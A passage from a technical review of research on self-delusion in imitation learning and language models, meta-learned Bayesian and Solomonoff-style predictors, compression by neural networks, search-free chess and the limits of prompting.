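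No real dataset meets these conditions. The practical version of their method therefore lets the agent explore the environment during training, though it still doesn't need to query the expert. One network learns to infer the hidden variable from how the environment responds, and another learns to imitate the recorded expert given that inference. On the bandit, the method closely matched the ideal interventional policy. They then tried it on three simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls may be swapped. It clearly beat plain imitation in all three, matched DAgger in two and came close in the third. But they had made these environments noisy so that the expert's actions would be a more reliable clue than the environment's responses. The results show that the method works where self-delusion is severe, but not how often that happens in practice.

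### When the actions are words

A language model's actions and observations are both text. The hidden variable may be a writer's intention, mood or private knowledge. If a user writes the first and third words of a sequence and the model writes the second, only the user's words should count as evidence about the user. The model's word still matters as context for interpreting the third word. Pre-training on human text doesn't teach the model to distinguish its own words from evidence, because other people wrote all of that text.

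Ortega and colleagues expected the effect to be small in many domains, because the model's own actions can add little false evidence when the observations already reveal the task. Vuorio and colleagues similarly expect the largest delusions where the expert's behaviour is reliable and the environment is noisy. So a chatbot should be at little risk when the user has explained a request clearly, and at more risk when it has to guess what the user wants.

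Douglas and colleagues argue that further training on a model's own behaviour removes the delusion. They tested this with a padlock of 15 switches. The first ten digits of its code are always the same and the last five vary. Experts who know the code set the switches correctly, so a small transformer trained on their games learns to expect success after the final flips, even when it chose those flips itself. Douglas and colleagues then trained it on games it had played itself, labelled as failures when the code was wrong. Their measure of delusion, the KL divergence between the true result and the model's prediction of it, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training mostly corrected its expectations rather than improving its play.

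Ortega and colleagues had warned of the opposite result. They wrote that if text from language models enters the web and later models learn from it, the new training will only confirm the old biases. The two claims are compatible because the padlock games recorded whether the lock opened, while a web page that wrongly credits Maxwell with a paper contains no such correction.

The player's skill can also be a hidden variable. Douglas and colleagues describe a game where a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and a user asks it for a winner's moves. It will open with a heart two times out of three, because most random players who open with a diamond later choose a heart and lose, even though the model itself would go on to choose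 two more diamonds and win. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and prove that, in a simplified setting, repeated training on the model's own wins leads to optimal play. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of training on its own games raised such a model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. They did not test full-scale language models.

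They also suggest that developers might deliberately leave such errors in place to limit what a powerful model can do. This safeguard looks risky if ordinary further training removes the errors.

Esanu (2024), in *Scrutinizing the foundations*, is less confident about further training. Esanu accepts that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes a model less prone to compounding its own errors, but thinks it does not explicitly deal with the confounding. Esanu connects the problem to Wittgenstein's puzzle that any course of action can be made to fit a rule, much as the deluded model predicts a prize in whichever box it opens. Esanu suggests that language models could drift towards solipsism and a private language "in a weak sense", losing touch with the world and with ordinary human usage.

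The prize-or-frog problem doesn't by itself imply such a drift. In a noisy version, further observations can still correct the model, unless its own actions outweigh them as they do in the bandit. Esanu's prediction better fits models that learn from one another's text without any check on whether it is true.

Reinforcement learning can supply the missing signal when the reward depends on the hidden fact, because a model that treats its guess about the author as evidence then loses reward whenever the guess is wrong. But if the raters don't know who wrote the paper either, they may reward a consistent story about Maxwell as highly as a correct answer. Training from human feedback also commonly includes a KL penalty for departing from the pre-trained model, the same kind of penalty that Grau-Moya studied in his earlier work. The pre-trained model learned to condition on every word, so the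 penalty may preserve some of the delusion.

### Evidence from language models

Grau-Moya is the third of five authors on *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. The study tested Google's Gemma 2 language models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on bandit problems. The models chose among coloured buttons 50 times, with their earlier choices and rewards listed in the prompt.

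With ten buttons, the smallest model tried only 40% of them on average and the two larger models tried 65%, even when they reasoned in writing before each choice. The models soon settled on the best button they had found so far. When asked to apply a standard exploration algorithm, the largest model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations, but it chose the best button already tried 58% of the time and the button the algorithm recommended only about 21% of the time.

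The result closest to self-delusion comes from an experiment in which Schmied and colleagues filled the history with random choices and repeated the last one up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, while the largest did so only 14% of the time. This looks like the conditioning runs in the bandit, except that the repeated choices came from a random policy and the experiment did not compare the model's own actions with someone else's. Simple copying would also explain the result. The conference version lists supervised pre-training or insufficient ability as possible causes.

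Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and choices helped. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the smallest model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%, though it still chose that action often after many repetitions. The model also tried 12% more of the buttons. In tic-tac-toe, its average return against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75.

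Plain imitation also worked well. After training on 32,000 recorded games of the exploration algorithm, the small model did about as well as the algorithm. The causal account would predict this, because the algorithm bases its choices only on results that the model can also see, so no hidden expert knowledge confounds the recordings. The comparison shows that learning from recordings isn't always a problem, though Schmied and colleagues did not design it to test self-delusion.

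*Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* describes a method closer to the one Douglas and colleagues studied. The method repeatedly trains a language model on records of decisions that earned nearly as much reward as the best choices would have. Better decisions alone would not show that the model has stopped treating its actions as evidence, since it could also have improved by learning to explore more.

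Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether earlier errors in a model's context cause later ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, processed a list of records and numbered each answer. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. The wrong count persisted in all 20 runs, but a reminder of the correct count before every message corrected it within one or two steps. This resembles self-delusion, but a model that simply adds 1 to the previous number would behave the same way.

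In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) varied the error rate of the whole history in a task where models kept a running sum of numbers looked up in a list. The more wrong answers the researchers put into the earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long histories that contained no errors, but they still showed this "self-conditioning". The prompt contained all the information needed for each sum, so there was no hidden task to infer. A model might still take the errors as a sign that it is continuing the work of a careless writer, which would be close to self-delusion. To test that, researchers would have to show a model the same errors once as its own and once as another writer's.

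Qwen3 models that learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected by their earlier answers, even when all of them were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The training may have made the models aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations, or the models may have worked more independently because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. The second explanation is plausible because removing old turns also helped models that do not reason first. The result therefore can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

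Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of language-model agents on three more realistic benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. They caution that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

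## Can a neural network learn to predict any computable pattern?

The remedy for self-delusion used meta-learning to train a network to infer its task from context. The same kind of training can teach a network to approximate a Bayesian predictor without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. A Bayesian predictor averages the forecasts of all its hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The training tasks determine which hypotheses the network learns to weigh, so Grau-Moya and his colleagues have asked how broad those tasks can become.

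Suppose a trainer has two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. For each training sequence, the trainer picks a coin at random and flips it repeatedly. Before every flip the network gives a probability of heads, and it is penalised by the log-loss, −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the actual result. Half of all sequences begin with heads, and 41% begin with two heads (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01). After one head, the next flip is heads 82% of the time, so 0.82 is the forecast with the lowest average log-loss. Bayes' rule gives the same forecast, because one head raises the probability of the first coin from 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second head would raise the forecast to 0.89, and a tail instead would return it to 0.5.

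The argument holds for any set of tasks. If ξ is the distribution of the training sequences and ρ is the network's distribution, the network's average excess log-loss is KL(ξ || ρ), so the best possible network reproduces ξ exactly. ξ is a mixture of the tasks, so each task's frequency in training acts as its prior. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang et al., 2023) states that for a network to reach this optimum, some setting of its weights must represent the Bayesian predictor, and training must find that setting. The network also needs memory, because without access to earlier coin flips it could do no better than answer 0.5 every time.

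Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, had already confirmed the prediction on coin flips and simple bandits. Genewein and colleagues, including Grau-Moya, extended it to coins whose bias changes at hidden moments. One such source has an exact Bayesian algorithm, which averages over many ways of cutting the sequence into segments. The networks came within about 0.01 nats (units of log-loss) of its regret over 256 flips. A network trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, as did the exact algorithm designed for the first, so the network seems to have learned the prior as well.

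### Training for risk and ambiguity

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises only its average reward, so it is indifferent between a certain reward of 0.5 and a coin flip that pays 1 or 0. It also treats an urn of unknown composition as if it knew the odds. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) tried to meta-train agents without these tendencies by changing the process that generates the agents' experience.

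Grau-Moya's earlier free-energy model, in which a cautious agent overweights bad outcomes, suggests why this can work. An ordinary learner would also become cautious if its simulator showed it bad outcomes more often than they occur in reality. Ambiguity is harder because a forecast of 0.5 may come from a coin known to be fair or from complete ignorance, and the agent has to tell these apart. In urn tasks and small gridworlds, agents trained with the modified methods became sensitive to risk and ambiguity. The tasks were simple, and a designer would still have to decide how cautious an agent should be.

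### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The coin example has two hypotheses. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that uses every computer program as a hypothesis. It needs a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Solomonoff prior gives a sequence x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program 10 bits longer than another weighs 1,024 times less. To predict the next symbol a, the predictor divides M(xa) by M(x). If only two programs fit the data so far, a 20-bit program that continues with 0 and a 30-bit program that continues with 1, it gives 0 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999.

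This predictor has a strong guarantee. If any computable source μ generates the data, the total expected squared error of the forecasts satisfies

Σ E[Σ (M(a | past) − μ(a | past))²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where the outer sum runs over all time steps, the inner one over the possible next symbols, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the source. For a source with a 100-bit program, the total is at most 69, however long the sequence runs. When the source is a fixed sequence of zeros and ones with an N-bit program, a simpler argument limits the number of wrong guesses to N. Every wrong guess eliminates programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The correct program starts with weight 2^(−N), so this can happen at most N times.

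No computer can run the predictor exactly, because some programs run forever without producing output and no general method can identify them all. The guarantee also depends on the universal machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a poor choice of machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large.

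### Random programs as training data

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks towards this ideal. Grau-Moya is the first of four equal contributors, with Tim Genewein, Marcus Hutter and Laurent Orseau. If a task's frequency in training becomes its prior, as in the coin example, then a network can learn the Solomonoff prior by training on tasks that occur with exactly the probabilities that prior assigns.

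Such tasks are easy to generate in principle. Random bits form a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so a universal machine fed with random bits produces outputs distributed according to the Solomonoff prior. In practice, Grau-Moya and colleagues have to limit the programs' length, running time and output length. They proved that the frequencies of the sampled outputs converge to the Solomonoff prior as these limits and the number of samples go to infinity. A network trained on these outputs also converges to the prior if it has enough capacity to represent the distribution and training finds the right weights. They call these last two assumptions "unrealistic".

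Most random programs do very little, so it helps to sample them in other ways. A second theorem shows that the resulting predictor is still universal if the sampling rule is computable, gives every finite program some chance, and makes that chance approach zero as programs get longer. The predictor then corresponds to a different universal machine. In the language used for the experiments, a better sampling rule produced 137 times as many interesting programs. Choosing the rule might also let researchers favour programs that resemble human tasks.

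That language, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions, which move along a memory tape, add or subtract one, jump, and print. The researchers ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 symbols of output.

Grau-Moya and his colleagues trained five kinds of network: transformers, plain recurrent networks, recurrent networks with a stack as extra memory, recurrent networks with a tape as extra memory, and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks designed to retain information for longer. They trained each kind in three sizes, three times per size. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, with 128 sequences of 256 symbols per step, or 64 million sequences in total. Some networks learned from the program outputs, others from variable-order Markov sources, and others from a set of 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a string.

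### What the networks learned

In a variable-order Markov source, the probability of the next symbol depends on the last few symbols, and how many of them matter varies with the context. An exact Bayesian predictor exists for these sources. On sequences of the training length, the largest transformer matched the exact predictor's regret, and the largest LSTM came close. Both networks' predictions also nearly matched the exact predictor's on individual sequences. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a network can learn to average over many simple programs.

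Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for the BrainPhoque programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks' loss with an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. They derived this limit from the program behind each sequence, after removing its useless instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than the limit without seeing the programs, and larger networks did better. But the ideal predictor's loss may be much lower than the limit, because many other programs may produce the same output and the ideal predictor adds up the weights of all of them. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how far the networks are from the ideal.

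The researchers also tested whether training on random programs helps with other problems. On the 15 algorithmic tasks, transformers trained only on program outputs showed a small increase in accuracy. LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources. These results suggest that random programs contain some reusable patterns, but only weakly support the idea that they can teach general problem-solving.

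The transformers failed on test sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. LSTMs did best at this length on the Markov sources, and the exact predictor handles sequences of any length. So a network that matches the Bayesian answer almost perfectly at one length may not have learned a method that works at another.

Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction. A universal predictor must handle patterns however much memory and computing time they take to produce. These networks learned from programs that ran for at most 1,000 steps, and a transformer with a fixed context window can use only a limited part of the preceding sequence. In theory, larger networks and looser limits can bring the approximation closer to Solomonoff induction, but no finite network can match it exactly.

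### Small average errors and large rare ones

The convergence result applies to a perfectly trained network. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied how the guarantee weakens when the network's average log-loss exceeds the optimum by a small gap η. Averaged over the training tasks, the extra squared error is at most η ln 2, so a gap of 0.01 bits adds at most 0.007.

The error on a single rare task can be very large. Suppose an opening string appears in only one training sequence in a million, nearly always from one source that begins that way every time. A predictor could be ideal everywhere else but give 0 and 1 equal probability for 10,000 symbols after this opening. Its average log-loss would rise by at most 0.01 bits, because the opening is so rare. On the rare source, however, its squared error would be 0.5 at each of the 10,000 steps, or 5,000 in total, compared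 with at most about 14 for the ideal predictor.

Li and Teng proved that the worst case grows in proportion to η/w, where w is the task's prior probability. For the Solomonoff prior, w roughly halves with each extra bit in the source's shortest program, so the guarantee is weakest for complex sources. A network with excellent average results could still fail badly on one of them, although the proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces such failures.

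As a remedy, the same analysis suggests giving an important family of tasks a fixed share of the training data. The bound then depends on that share, however rare the family was before. With a share of 1% and a gap of 0.01 bits, the average extra error on the family is at most about 9, compared with a predictor designed for that family alone. Li and Teng see this as support for mixing synthetic program data with real data, which Grau-Moya and colleagues had proposed. When the data are finite, Li and Teng's proofs assume that training and test sequences have the same length, so they don't explain why the transformers failed on longer sequences.

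### Memory and length

An earlier paper, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2022), introduced the 15 algorithmic tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts problems by the memory they require, from a fixed number of states through a stack and a finite tape to an unlimited tape. The researchers trained networks on one task at a time and found that a stack or tape helped. In the 2024 study, however, networks with a tape were among the worst on the Markov sources. When one network had to learn all 15 tasks together, the largest transformer did best by a clear margin, but only on sequences of the training length.

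A likely reason transformers fail at greater lengths is that they receive a code for each symbol's position, and the codes for later positions never appeared in training. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023), which Grau-Moya co-wrote, addresses this by drawing positions at random, in increasing order, from a range much longer than the training sequences, so the network encounters large position numbers even in short sequences. This improves performance on longer inputs but doesn't guarantee that the network has learned a procedure that works at every length.

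### Prediction as compression

A good predictor can also compress data, because a suitable code uses about −log2 P bits for a symbol that the predictor gave probability P. In the coin example, a second head takes 0.29 bits instead of the usual one bit. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), another joint paper, applied this to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters trained on text. Chinchilla compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, a format made for images.

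These figures leave out the size of the model, which is needed to decompress the files. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for models small enough to be worth using even when their size is included. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, report that models with up to 20 million parameters can beat standard compressors on a gigabyte of data, but only on the kinds of data they were trained on. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that neural networks now hold the records for lossless compression of text, images and driving video. The leading entry for the Hutter Prize, which rewards the smallest compressed version of a gigabyte of Wikipedia, uses an ensemble of networks.

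In their 2026 review, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that language models, trained on text and code from many sources, are among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a model can compress well using statistical regularities alone, so strong compression doesn't show that it weighs programs by their length. This objection is sound, and also applies to networks that beat the loose limit on program data. The networks' match with exact predictors on Markov sources is better evidence of Bayesian averaging, though over a much narrower class of hypotheses.

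Large language models also depart measurably from Bayesian behaviour. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's forecasts should not drift on average as it continues a sequence with its own samples. The review cites Falck and colleagues, who found systematic violations of this rule in leading models. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues respond that the theory guarantees Bayesian behaviour only when training reaches its optimum, and they acknowledge that the gap to Solomonoff induction is still large.

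Another difficulty, raised by Young, is that Solomonoff's predictor continues a single sequence, whereas a language model first learns from a collection of separate documents. Joining the documents into one string could add information that isn't in any of them, such as their order. Young instead proposes keeping a distribution over many Solomonoff priors and updating it on each document. The 2024 experiments largely avoid this problem because they compare a trained network with Solomonoff induction on one new sequence at a time.

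### Chess with and without search

Chess programs usually search through possible continuations before each move. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), which Grau-Moya co-wrote, trained transformers to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a strong chess engine, on positions from 10 million games. The largest, with 270 million parameters, played strong chess and solved difficult puzzles, including ones that did not appear in training, without running a search program. It didn't fully match Stockfish, and the 2026 review leaves open whether a larger model would.

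The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, later reported that transformers adapted to chess performed better at a similar size with less computation. Other researchers found that intermediate layers of a Leela network represent future positions. A network without explicit search may therefore still look ahead internally, although nobody has fully analysed the 2024 models.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025; Grau-Moya is the eighth of 16 authors) takes nearly the opposite approach. A language model writes a program that simulates a game's rules, and a separate planning algorithm uses it to search for good moves. For a new game, this method needs a correct description of the rules rather than the hundreds of millions of evaluated positions that the chess transformer needed for chess alone. People can also read the code and test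 it against recorded games. But if the code contains an incorrect rule, the planner may plan using that rule.

### What a prompt can do

If a network approximates a Bayesian predictor, a prompt works as evidence about the task. Suppose a network has trained on flips of coins with every possible bias. A prompt with 70 heads and 30 tails will make it predict heads with about 70% probability, without any change to its weights. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Wenliang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a single target task with a positive prior probability, some prompt always makes the posterior concentrate on that task.

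A prompt cannot give weight to a task that the prior excludes. For the network trained only on the 0.9 and 0.1 coins, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is not among the hypotheses. The network's forecast for heads rises from 0.5 to 0.82 when heads lead tails by one, and to 0.89 when they lead by two. A long run of flips from the new coin would therefore put nearly all the weight on the 0.9 coin.

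Prompting may also fail to make a network predict according to a mixture of tasks, even when the network was trained on every task in it. Suppose a user wants the network trained on all biases to expect either a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin, with equal probability. A prompt with mostly heads favours coins near 0.8, one with mostly tails favours coins near 0.2, and one with equal numbers of each favours a fair coin. Longer prompts narrow the posterior around a single value, so no prompt concentrates it on both. Further training can overcome this limit because changing the weights changes the prior.

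Even when a good prompt exists, it may be hard to find or understand. *Why is prompting hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2025) reports this difficulty for predictors of simple binary sequences, including an exact Bayesian predictor. So an odd-looking prompt that works well is not by itself a sign that a network reasons badly. It is still unknown whether short prompts could steer Solomonoff's predictor to near-optimal performance on any task a user chooses.
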